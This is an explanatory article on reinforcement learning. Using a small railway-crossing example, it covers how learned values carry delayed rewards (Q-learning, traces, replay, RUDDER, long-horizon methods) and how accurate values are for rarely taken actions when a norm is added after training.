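# How learned value functions carry reward information in reinforcement learning, and whether constraints can be added after training

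## What are rewards, value functions, policies and norms?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent receives numbers called rewards after its actions, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise their total over time. Researchers have applied it to strategy games, robots, stratospheric balloons and, with rewards derived from human judgments, language models.

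Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, so most agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation or action. The estimate reflects the rewards the designer chose for training. If someone later wants the agent to obey a rule that played no part in those rewards, the values reflect only the original rewards, and it is not obvious how useful they still are.

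### The task and its rewards

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this as a requirement that the designer's description of the state include anything from the past that affects the future.

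A small task illustrates the definitions. An agent starts at S and has to reach a goal. The action "short" takes it to M, where it can "cross" to the goal or "wait" at M. The action "long" takes it to A, then B, then the goal. M could be the edge of a railway line, and A and B the two ends of a footbridge. Nothing is random, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Optimal Q-value |
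|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | short | M | 0 | 9 |
| S | long | A | 0 | 8.1 |
| M | cross | goal | 10 | 10 |
| M | wait | M | 0 | 9 |
| A | continue | B | 0 | 9 |
| B | continue | goal | 10 | 10 |

The goal is an absorbing state, so once the agent reaches it, the agent stays there, earns no more reward, and the episode ends. After training, someone adds a rule that forbids crossing at M.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor γ. If $r_t$ is the reward for the action at time $t$, then

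$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

Taking the short route and crossing at once gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The long route leads to the same reward of 10 one step later, so its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it makes the agent prefer rewards that come sooner. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so γ = 0.9 means a 10% risk of stopping each time. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so both actions at S score 0. With γ = 1, both score 10, and so does waiting at M, because the agent can always cross later. Neither setting gives the agent a reason to choose one route over the other, so the preference for "short" in the example comes entirely from the discount.

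### Value functions and the Bellman equations

A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows π. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return for an agent that takes action $a$ in $s$, whatever π would have recommended, and follows π from then on. Their difference is the advantage,

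$$\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual conduct in that state. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the advantages in any state average to zero.

All of these quantities look ahead over a whole future, but a relation between neighbouring states is enough to determine them. For a fixed policy the relation is the Bellman equation:

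$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr).$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent expects on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever it lands. The Q-function obeys the same kind of equation:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_\pi(s',a')\Bigr).$$

Suppose the agent chooses its action by tossing a fair coin at S and each time it is at M. Then V(M) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9 × V(M), which gives about 9.09. So "short" is worth 0.9 × 9.09, or about 8.18, while "long" is still worth 8.1. The state value of S is the average, 8.14, and the advantage of "short" is 0.04.

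An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Its values, written $V^*$ and $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equations, in which a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr),$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Bigr).$$

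When each action has only one possible outcome, the sum over next states reduces to a single term. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the equations in this simpler form, which fits the example. The values can be calculated backwards from the goal. Crossing is worth 10, so M is also worth 10, which makes "short" worth 9. Waiting at M is also worth 9, because the agent loses one step and then crosses.

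At S, the Q-value of "short" is 0.9 higher than that of "long". For the coin-tossing agent the difference was only 0.08, although the rewards and the map were the same, because that agent behaved differently at M. A Q-value at S therefore depends on what the agent will do later, and the value of 9 for "short" assumes that it will cross.

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Sutton and Barto point out that acting greedily on $Q^*$ is optimal over the long run, even though the agent compares only its immediate options, because the values already include the rewards expected later. They add that an agent with only $V^*$ must look one step ahead, which requires knowing where each action leads and what reward it brings. An agent with $Q^*$ doesn't need this knowledge, because its table or network already stores the result of that look-ahead for every action.

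Agents can seldom solve the optimality equations exactly. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that the fastest computers of their day would need thousands of years to solve the equations for it. Instead, agents learn approximate values from experience by making many small corrections.

### Q-functions and policy networks

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes value-based methods, which define the policy implicitly through a value function, from policy optimisation methods, which represent it explicitly as a function with its own parameters. A deep Q-network, for example, is a value-based neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy optimisation method, trains a network that outputs action probabilities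 directly. Policy networks are convenient when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because the agent does not have to search infinitely many actions for the one with the highest Q-value.

Many methods train both kinds of function side by side. In these actor-critic methods the actor is the policy and the critic is a value or advantage estimate that makes the policy's training less noisy. A survey of common methods in Murphy shows how much the products of training vary:

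| Method | What training produces |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, SARSA | a Q-function |
| REINFORCE | a policy |
| A2C | a policy and state values |
| TRPO, PPO | a policy and an advantage estimate |
| DDPG, soft actor-critic | a policy and a Q-function |
| Model-based methods | a model of the transitions |

A trained REINFORCE agent keeps no record of how good the rejected actions were, whereas a trained Q-learning agent consists entirely of estimates of how good each action is, including the ones it rejects.

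### Norms

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to express what the agent should achieve, not how. Rules that people add afterwards are very often about how the agent should achieve it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines a norm as a statement of obligation, permission or prohibition. Norms can be legal, social or ethical in origin. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) mentions traffic law, queuing in public places and fairness in automated decisions.

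Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies such statements, writes O for "it is obligatory that", F for "it is forbidden that" and P for "it is permitted that". In the traditional scheme, one operator is enough to define the others. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) opens with the example of a borrowed car. You have an obligation to return it to your friend by noon. Returning it with a full battery is optional, meaning that you are permitted to do so and permitted not to. The rule against driving through a red light is a prohibition, and an ambulance on an emergency call is an exception to it. The ambulance driver has a stronger kind of permission than the car borrower because it overrides a prohibition, whereas no rule covered the full battery. Neufeld,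 Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, reserve the term "strong permission" for permission that overrides a prohibition.

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when someone has violated another obligation. For example, you ought to return library books by the due date, and if you do not, you must pay a fine (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*). *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a machine that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to see that an order goes out next. These obligations are hard to formalise. Suppose you promise to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise, and if you keep it, you ought not to apologise. If you break it, you ought to apologise, and you do break it. These statements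 seem consistent to people, but the obvious translation into standard deontic logic implies both a duty to apologise and a duty not to.

Making up for a violation is easily confused with having had permission. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) illustrates the difference with a fictional privacy act. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but accepts destroying the data unread as a defence. It also forbids collecting medical information, except by those with permission to collect personal information. Suppose a firm without a court order collects both, then destroys the personal data unread. This makes up for the personal-data violation, but the firm never had permission to collect personal data, so its collection of medical data remains illegal. A program that treated "excused" as "permitted" would wrongly conclude that the medical collection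 was legal.

Norms also differ in when they have to be met. The ban on crossing at M is a maintenance obligation, which has to be met at every moment while it is in force. The duty to return the car by noon is an achievement obligation, which has to be met once before its deadline.

### How a norm differs from a safety limit

A safety limit is a bound that the designer wants the system to stay within, such as a maximum speed or a minimum battery charge. In the constrained Markov decision process, one standard formalism, the agent maximises one reward signal while keeping others within set bounds. Such a bound separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, but on its own it doesn't specify what the system should do after a breach.

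Norms also have to cover what happens after a violation. Governatori's central observation is that an agent can violate an obligation without breaking the system of rules that contains it, and that a violation followed by the right compensation is still legal, though less than ideal. He also shows the problem with writing a norm simply as "A never happens". If a designer adds a duty that applies when this formula is true and A happens anyway, the duty can never apply, because its condition contradicts itself.

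A locked gate at M would change the transitions, so "cross" would no longer lead to the goal. The rule against crossing changes neither the transitions nor the rewards, so crossing still leads to the goal and gives a reward of 10. A single flat ban is the simplest kind of norm, and the agent can always comply with this one at M by waiting, even if waiting gives no reward. Treating this ban as a hard limit therefore causes no logical problem. The distinction between a norm and a hard limit starts to matter when there are exceptions or contrary-to-duty obligations, or when every available action violates some norm.

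Norms that depend on the past pose a further difficulty for a trained agent. If the state does not record a violation, a policy that takes only the state as input cannot respond to it. Neufeld and colleagues solve this by adding small automata to the state to track each norm, but they do so before training.

### What "after training" means

A constraint is added after training if it is introduced once the weights of the agent's networks (or the entries of its table) are fixed. A designer can still train the agent further, but this changes those weights or entries and produces a different agent. Without further training, the designer's options depend on what else is still available.

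There may be no model of the environment, since Q-learning and PPO do not need one. Neufeld and colleagues note that methods for correcting a finished policy require an abstract model if they plan a minimal change to the agent's decisions. The Q-function may be missing too, either because the method never learned one or because nobody kept the critic, which the agent does not need in order to act. The training data may also be gone. Deep Q-networks store recent transitions in a replay memory during training, and a designer who still has that memory can estimate new quantities from it without running the agent again. Every approach also needs a way to tell when the rule applies, which here means recognising M and knowing which action counts as crossing.

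In the example, a designer who has only the policy can see that the agent takes the short route and then crosses. With the Q-function, the designer can also see that the long route has a value of 8.1, compared with 9 for the short route. To find out that crossing is the only way to leave M, the designer needs a model of the environment or logged data in which the agent happened to wait at M.

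## How does a delayed reward reach the value of earlier actions?

In the railway example, only the last action on each route earns a reward, yet the trained agent has a value of 9 for "short" at S. A learning agent starts with arbitrary values and corrects them as it acts, so information about the reward has to spread backward from the goal to earlier actions.

### One-step updates

In Q-learning, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, arrives in $s'$ and then changes a single entry of its table:

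$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Bigr).$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The sum $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target, and the gap between the target and the old entry is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The target contains a learned value, so the agent corrects one estimate with another. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

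Suppose every entry starts at zero and α = 1, so each update replaces the old entry with the target. In the first episode, the agent takes the short route and then crosses. The update for "short" comes first and changes nothing, because the reward is 0 and every value at M is still 0. Crossing then sets Q(M, cross) to 10, and the episode ends. When the agent takes "short" again in the second episode, the target is 0.9 × 10, so Q(S, short) becomes 9.

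With α = 0.5 the same route gives these values at the end of each episode:

| Episode | Q(M, cross) | Q(S, short) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 6.19 |

In each episode, the value at M moves half of its remaining distance to 10. The value at S also moves halfway to its target, but that target changes as the value at M rises. In the third episode the target is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, so the value at S rises from 2.25 to 4.5. Designers accept this slowness because most tasks involve chance. With α = 1, each value would reflect only the latest outcome, while a smaller α averages over many.

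The long route has one more transition and needs one more episode. At α = 1 the first trip sets the value at B, the second sets the value at A, and the third sets Q(S, long). By the same reasoning, a reward that arrives on the hundredth transition cannot affect the value of the first action until the hundredth episode. Once learning has settled, the table looks like this:

| State and action | Target | Trained value | Earliest episode on that route, α = 1 |
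|---|---|---|---|
| M, cross | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B, continue | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| M, wait | 0.9 × 10 | 9 | 2 |
| A, continue | 0.9 × 10 | 9 | 2 |
| S, short | 0.9 × 10 | 9 | 2 |
| S, long | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 | 3 |

The agent learns these values only if it tries every action. A purely greedy agent that found the short route first would never take the long one, and Q(S, long) would stay at 0. Agents therefore explore, most simply by choosing a random action a small fraction of the time.

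Exploration does not lower the values in Q-learning, because the target uses the best next action even if the agent then does something else. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent takes next. For the agent that tosses a coin at S and M, SARSA's value for "short" would settle around 8.18, while Q-learning's would still be 9.

### Monte Carlo returns, n-step returns and traces

A Monte Carlo agent waits until the episode ends, then moves each value towards the return that followed. With α = 1, one trip along the short route sets Q(S, short) to 9. With α = 0.5, three trips bring it to 7.875, compared with 4.5 for Q-learning.

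The drawback is that a return depends on everything that happens after the action. If the agent takes "short", waits twice and then crosses, the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which makes the short route look worse than the long one. Averaging over many episodes reduces this noise slowly. For the coin-tossing agent, returns after "short" have a standard deviation of about 1.06, but the two routes differ in value by only 0.08. The agent would need about 170 trips along the short route to bring the standard error of its average down to about 0.08.

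One-step targets have much less variance because they depend on only one random reward and one random transition. But they are biased while the estimated value of the next state is wrong. In the first episode above, the target for "short" used a value of 0 for M when the correct value was 10.

An n-step return lies between the two. The agent adds up n real rewards and only then falls back on a learned value:

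$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n}, a).$$

With n = 2, one target covers the whole short route, so "short" gets its value of 9 in the first episode. But if the agent waits once at M, the two-step target for "short" is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. This target is biased because it includes an action that the greedy policy would never take, and more accurate values do not remove this kind of bias.

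Eligibility traces blend returns of all lengths. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trace as a weight on each state-action pair that jumps when the agent visits the pair and then decays exponentially. Each step multiplies the trace by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The agent applies every TD error to all pairs at once, in proportion to their traces. In the first episode with α = 1, crossing produces a TD error of 10. By then the trace of "short" has decayed to 0.9λ, so the value of "short" rises to 9λ. That is 0 for λ = 0, as in one-step learning, and 9 for λ = 1, as in Monte Carlo learning. In a deep network, the trace has one component per network parameter instead of one per table entry.

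Traces can also carry the effect of poor actions backwards, which biases the values of earlier actions. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two older methods that handle this differently. Watkins's Q(λ) cuts the trace whenever the agent takes a non-greedy action, while Peng's Q(λ) keeps it. Cutting the trace avoids the bias, but an agent that explores often will cut its traces often and lose much of the learning speed they provide.

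### Replay memories and target networks

Deep Q-networks add two devices that change how quickly a reward spreads. One is a target network, which *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) describes as a lagging copy of the main network, refreshed every C steps and constant in between. The copy supplies the targets, so they don't shift with every update. This makes training more stable but delays the spread of reward. Until the first refresh, the target for "short" depends on the copy's untrained values for M, no matter how often the agent has crossed.

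If the network stored each state's value separately, the reward could move back only one transition per refresh. With a refresh every C = 1,000 steps, it would take 50 refreshes, or 50,000 steps, to reach an action 50 transitions earlier. Real networks can be faster because similar states share parameters, so raising the value of one state also raises the values of similar states, even when those increases are unwarranted.

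The other device is the replay memory, which stores transitions for the agent to draw at random and learn from repeatedly. Replaying the first trip can be enough, so the agent no longer has to take the short route a second time. But the order of the draws matters, and *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) points out that random sampling does not guarantee that the agent updates a later transition before the earlier one that depends on it. Suppose the memory holds one episode of k transitions with a reward at the end, and α = 1. The agent has to draw the last transition, then later the one before it, and so on. Each stage takes k draws on average, so the whole chain takes about k². That is 4 draws for the short route and 9 for the long one, but 10,000 for a route of 100 transitions.

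Replaying the episode backwards takes exactly k updates. In an example from *Episodic Backward Update*, the agent doubles back on its way to the goal, and replaying its five transitions backwards finds the best path in five updates. The method uses α = 1 within an episode because a smaller learning rate would shrink the reward at every step. With α = 0.5, about a thousandth of the reward would remain after ten backward steps.

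Several papers update values in reverse order. *Experience Replay Using Transition Sequences* (2017) replays sequences backward to spread information faster, and notes that researchers have observed a similar reverse replay in animals. *Reverse Experience Replay* (2019) bases a sampling scheme on the same idea. *ReversedQ* (2026) replaces the forward pass of an existing algorithm with a backward one, on the grounds that forward updates pass on estimates from earlier and probably worse episodes.

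Backward replay makes it harder to prove that Q-learning converges. Such proofs usually treat the randomness in each target as noise that averages to zero, given the current table. Once a backward pass has begun, the table already reflects what happened later in the same episode, so this step of the proof fails. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) repairs the step for one algorithm by comparing every target with the table as it stood before the replay began. The remaining error is bounded by the sum of the learning rates used during the replay.

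### Advantages in policy-gradient methods

Methods such as A2C and PPO change the policy directly. They make an action more probable if things went better than expected after it, and less probable if they went worse. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters, is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

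In practice the agent can only estimate the advantage, most simply as the return minus the critic's value for the state. For the coin-tossing agent, the value of S is 8.14 and the true advantage of "short" is 0.04. If the agent takes "short" and crosses at once, the return is 9, so the estimated advantage is +0.86 and the update makes "short" more probable. If it takes "short" but waits twice before crossing, the estimate is −0.85 and the update makes "short" less probable, even though it was the waiting that lowered the return.

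Subtracting the state's value does not change the average direction of the gradient, as Pignatelli and colleagues explain, but it usually makes the gradient estimates less noisy. Without it, every return in the example would be positive, and every episode would increase the probability of whatever the agent had done. The agent can reduce the noise further by replacing part of the return with the critic's estimate for a later state. This again trades bias against variance, and PPO implementations commonly set the balance with the same λ-weighting that eligibility traces use.

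### What makes credit hard to assign

The temporal credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961, is to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. Pignatelli and colleagues define it as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. They list delayed effects, transpositions and actions with little influence as the main difficulties.

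In one example of a delayed effect, an agent has to pick up a key to open a door later. An untrained agent may happen to pick up the key, take hundreds of irrelevant actions and then go through the door. One-step updates and eligibility traces both give more credit to recent actions, so the irrelevant actions receive more credit than picking up the key. In other tasks, the reward merely arrives late and nothing the agent does after the crucial action matters, so the agent has to learn to ignore everything in between.

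Transposition is a chess term for reaching the same position by different sequences of moves. The body of the survey calls the corresponding problem breadth. When many paths lead to the same outcome, no single decision is essential and credit is diluted. This seldom hurts performance, because good behaviour is easy to find, but the agent learns less about the alternatives. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that A2C and PPO tend to stop exploring after finding a few good paths, so their estimates for the others do not improve. In the railway task, an agent that has settled on the short route is unlikely to learn the value of the long one, which becomes the only permitted way to the goal once crossing is banned.

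Actions have little influence on reward when chance mostly determines what happens next, or when only a few states or sequences of actions lead to any reward. Researchers often confuse this with delay, but either can occur without the other. An action can have a large, reliable effect that arrives late, or an immediate effect that is almost always zero.

The survey also separates credit assignment from exploration. An agent that has never reached the goal has no success to learn from, so better credit assignment will not help it. If the data includes successes and the agent still fails to learn, the problem is credit assignment. Nobody knows what proportion of successes a given method needs to start working.

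Pignatelli and colleagues regard Q-values as a limited record of credit. Q-values are relatively easy to learn, but they contain little information beyond what the agent needs for its current task, and they are brittle when the environment changes.

### Redistributing a delayed reward

One way to make delayed rewards easier to learn from is to move them earlier. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposes rewarding each action immediately for the change it makes to the expected return. If the expected future reward is then always zero, estimating a Q-value only requires averaging immediate rewards. The paper compares this to deciding whether it is profitable to repair watches and sell them. Someone who already knows the average delivery cost can add it to the cost of each repair, and then only has to average the repair costs.

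They show that the ideal redistributed reward, without discounting, is the difference between consecutive Q-values of the original task:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = Q_\pi(s_t, a_t) - Q_\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The differences along an episode add up to the original return, so every policy earns the same total as before and the optimal policies don't change. Potential shaping also preserves the optimal policies, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that it keeps the original late reward, so learning can still be slow.

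The formula requires Q-values, which are hard to learn, so RUDDER approximates them with an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory for sequences. RUDDER trains the LSTM on completed episodes to predict the final return at every step, then rewards each action with the change in the prediction at that step. In the key-and-door task, suppose the prediction is 2 before the agent picks up the key, 8 right after, and 10 once the door is open. Picking up the key then receives a reward of 6, opening the door receives 2, and the actions in between receive 0.

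An ordinary network could also predict the return, but it has to do so afresh from each state, and any change in its error from one state to the next becomes a false reward. The LSTM's prediction tends to stay constant until something important happens. Another problem, called "explaining away" in the RUDDER paper, is that the last state of an episode often reveals the outcome by itself. If that state shows an open door, for example, a network could predict the return perfectly while ignoring the key. RUDDER therefore gives the network the differences between successive states, so that no single input sums up the past.

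With ideal reward redistribution, each new Q-value equals the old one minus an amount that depends only on the state. The advantages and the agent's ranking of actions in each state stay the same, but the Q-values no longer measure expected future reward, so comparing them across states is misleading.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks, with 100 trials for each delay. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a 15-by-15 grid. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while anything else gives 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning, traces or shaping wherever they compared them, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. This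 does not apply to every task. In the railway example, where nothing is random, the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to the length of the route.

The evidence from video games is weaker. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a PPO agent sped up learning on 32 and slowed it on 20, and final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. A fair coin tossed 52 times gives a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. The gains were considerable on Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences, and that redistribution can introduce false rewards.

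Later methods mostly changed how the return is split up. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two of them. IRCR spreads the return evenly over all steps, and RRD fits the rewards of a random subset of steps to the whole return. Pignatelli and colleagues found that such methods brought consistent improvements, but noted that there is no formal guarantee that they assign credit better than TD learning does.

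The approach is still in use. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's formula to language models that reason step by step, dividing the reward for a correct final answer among segments of the reasoning. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) tests redistribution in Crafter, a survival game in which achievements build on one another. The paper combines the rewards for technology achievements into a single reward at the end of the episode. Plain PPO could not learn this task. Two redistribution methods, LaRe and the newer EWM, performed about equally at a horizon of 150 steps, but EWM did about twice as well as LaRe at 1,000 steps.

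### Learning over thousands of steps

Most recent progress on long delays has come from changing the targets rather than the rewards. This work focuses on offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and on simulated robots that must reach a goal thousands of steps away.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, first showed that more data does not solve the problem. They gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. No method could solve all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involves rearranging eight cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger did not fix this.

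One experiment compared a one-step deep Q-network with a 64-step version on a combination lock, a row of up to 4,096 states in which the right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The two networks had similar TD errors, but the one-step network's values were much further from the true values. Its value error grew with distance from the end of the row because small errors accumulated as values passed from state to state.

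Xu and colleagues work out how this happens. Along a fixed route without discounting, the error in the first value is exactly the sum of the TD errors at all later steps. For n-step targets over a route of H steps, they derive the approximation

$$\text{(error at the start)}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Bigr)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2,$$

where $L$ is the average squared TD error and $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage of the recorded actions that the targets include. Take H = 1,000 and L = 0.01. One-step learning gives an error of about 3.2. With n = 64 and flawless recorded actions, the error falls to 0.4. But if the recorded actions are on average just 0.01 worse than the policy being evaluated, it rises to about 9.9. Long targets are excellent with good data and terrible with slightly flawed data.

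At each step, their method, HQL, therefore extends the target through the recorded action only if that action's learned value is at least as high as the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. In the railway example, suppose the record shows the agent taking "short", waiting twice and crossing. Once "cross" has a higher learned value than "wait", HQL stops at the first wait and uses the learned value of M, so the target for "short" is 9 instead of 7.29.

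On six groups of simulated robot tasks, HQL reached an average success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for the best fixed-length method. Without the check, the same method performed worst of all, so the improvement came from choosing which targets to extend. HQL extended only 23% of its targets beyond one step, and none beyond six. On eight manipulation tasks with episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, a version that treats 25 consecutive actions as one decision succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 53% for 100-step targets. That comparison used only one training run per task.

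A different approach shortens the chain of updates by joining stretches of a route. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, consider tasks in which the only aim is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, so that the value of a goal d steps away is γ to the power d. For any intermediate state w,

$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g),$$

with equality if w lies on a shortest path. In the railway example, M is one step from S and the goal is one step from M, so the value of the goal from S is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Joining two halves of equal length doubles the distance covered. A route of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds of joining, where one-step learning takes 1,000 updates in sequence.

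Transitive RL picks the dividing points at random and trains on long and short stretches in no particular order. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, divide each stretch at its midpoint and train on the shortest pieces first. Their method, DCRL, combines this with n-step updates that can link pieces of different recorded routes. They report these success rates, in per cent, on tasks with up to a billion recorded transitions:

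| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 93 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 19 | 92 | 47 | 97 | 100 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 13 | 53 | 37 | 51 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When Jeon and Lee reversed the order of training, so that the agent learned the longest stretches first, its success rate in the maze fell from 93% to 18%. Backward replay is faster than random replay because of the same dependence on order.

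DCRL averages 64 over the five tasks, compared with 55 for SHARSA, the best earlier method. SHARSA, by Park, Frans and colleagues, uses one policy to choose intermediate goals and another to reach them. SHARSA still does much better on the cube tasks, with 74% on four cubes and 15% on eight. Those tasks have shorter horizons than the maze, so delay cannot be the only thing that makes them hard.

HQL and DCRL are hard to rank. HQL reached only 28% in the giant maze, but it learned from far less recorded data and then kept training by acting in the environment. It also works with any reward, whereas Transitive RL and DCRL apply only to reaching goals and assume that actions have predictable results. When results depend on chance, the expected value of a product generally differs from the product of the expected values, so multiplying the values of two stretches no longer gives the right value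 for the combined stretch. HQL's weakness is that it uses its learned values to decide which recorded actions are good enough to follow, and those values are unreliable early in training.

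## How accurate are learned values for actions the agent seldom takes?

When a new rule forbids the action an agent prefers, the agent falls back on its second or third choice, which it has usually tried far less often. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained Atari agents that had 18 actions and, after the first 2% of training, picked one at random only 1% of the time. Once such an agent settles on a preferred action in some state, it tries each of the others about once in every 1,800 visits to that state.

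The learned value of an action the agent seldom takes can be wrong in two ways. If the railway agent never tries the long route, Q(S, long) stays at 0, which is an estimation error that more experience would fix. Q(M, wait) = 9 is exactly right for the original task, where the agent can cross after waiting. It becomes wrong if a rule forbids crossing, and more experience on the original task would not change it.

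### The maximum over noisy estimates

Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one, which Q-learning uses in its target, is likely to be an estimate that happens to be too high. Suppose the estimates for the two actions at S are each off by 1, upwards or downwards with equal chance. That gives four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for "short" (true value 9) | Estimate for "long" (true value 8.1) | Highest estimate | True value of the chosen action |
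|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 8 | 9 |
| Average | | 9.275 | 8.775 |

The highest estimate averages 9.275, but the best action is worth only 9. If an earlier state led to S, that state's target would include this excess, and so would the targets of the states before it.

The bias usually grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers m equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The expected overestimate is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for 18. More experience reduces the bias only slowly. For a simple task with k actions and random rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes four times as many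 episodes.

In one of the four cases above, the agent also chooses the wrong action. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) defines the action gap as the difference in true value between the best action and the second best, here 0.9. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) argues that noise does most harm when it is about as large as the gap. If the gap is much larger, the agent seldom chooses wrongly, and if it is tiny, a wrong choice loses little reward. But this reasoning is about the best action, and once a rule removes that action, the gap that matters is between the second and the third. Training did little to make the agent's estimate of that gap accurate.

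The standard remedy for the upward bias is Double Q-learning, which Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, introduced. The agent keeps two tables and uses each experience to update only one of them, picked at random. When it updates the first table, the target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\bigr),$$

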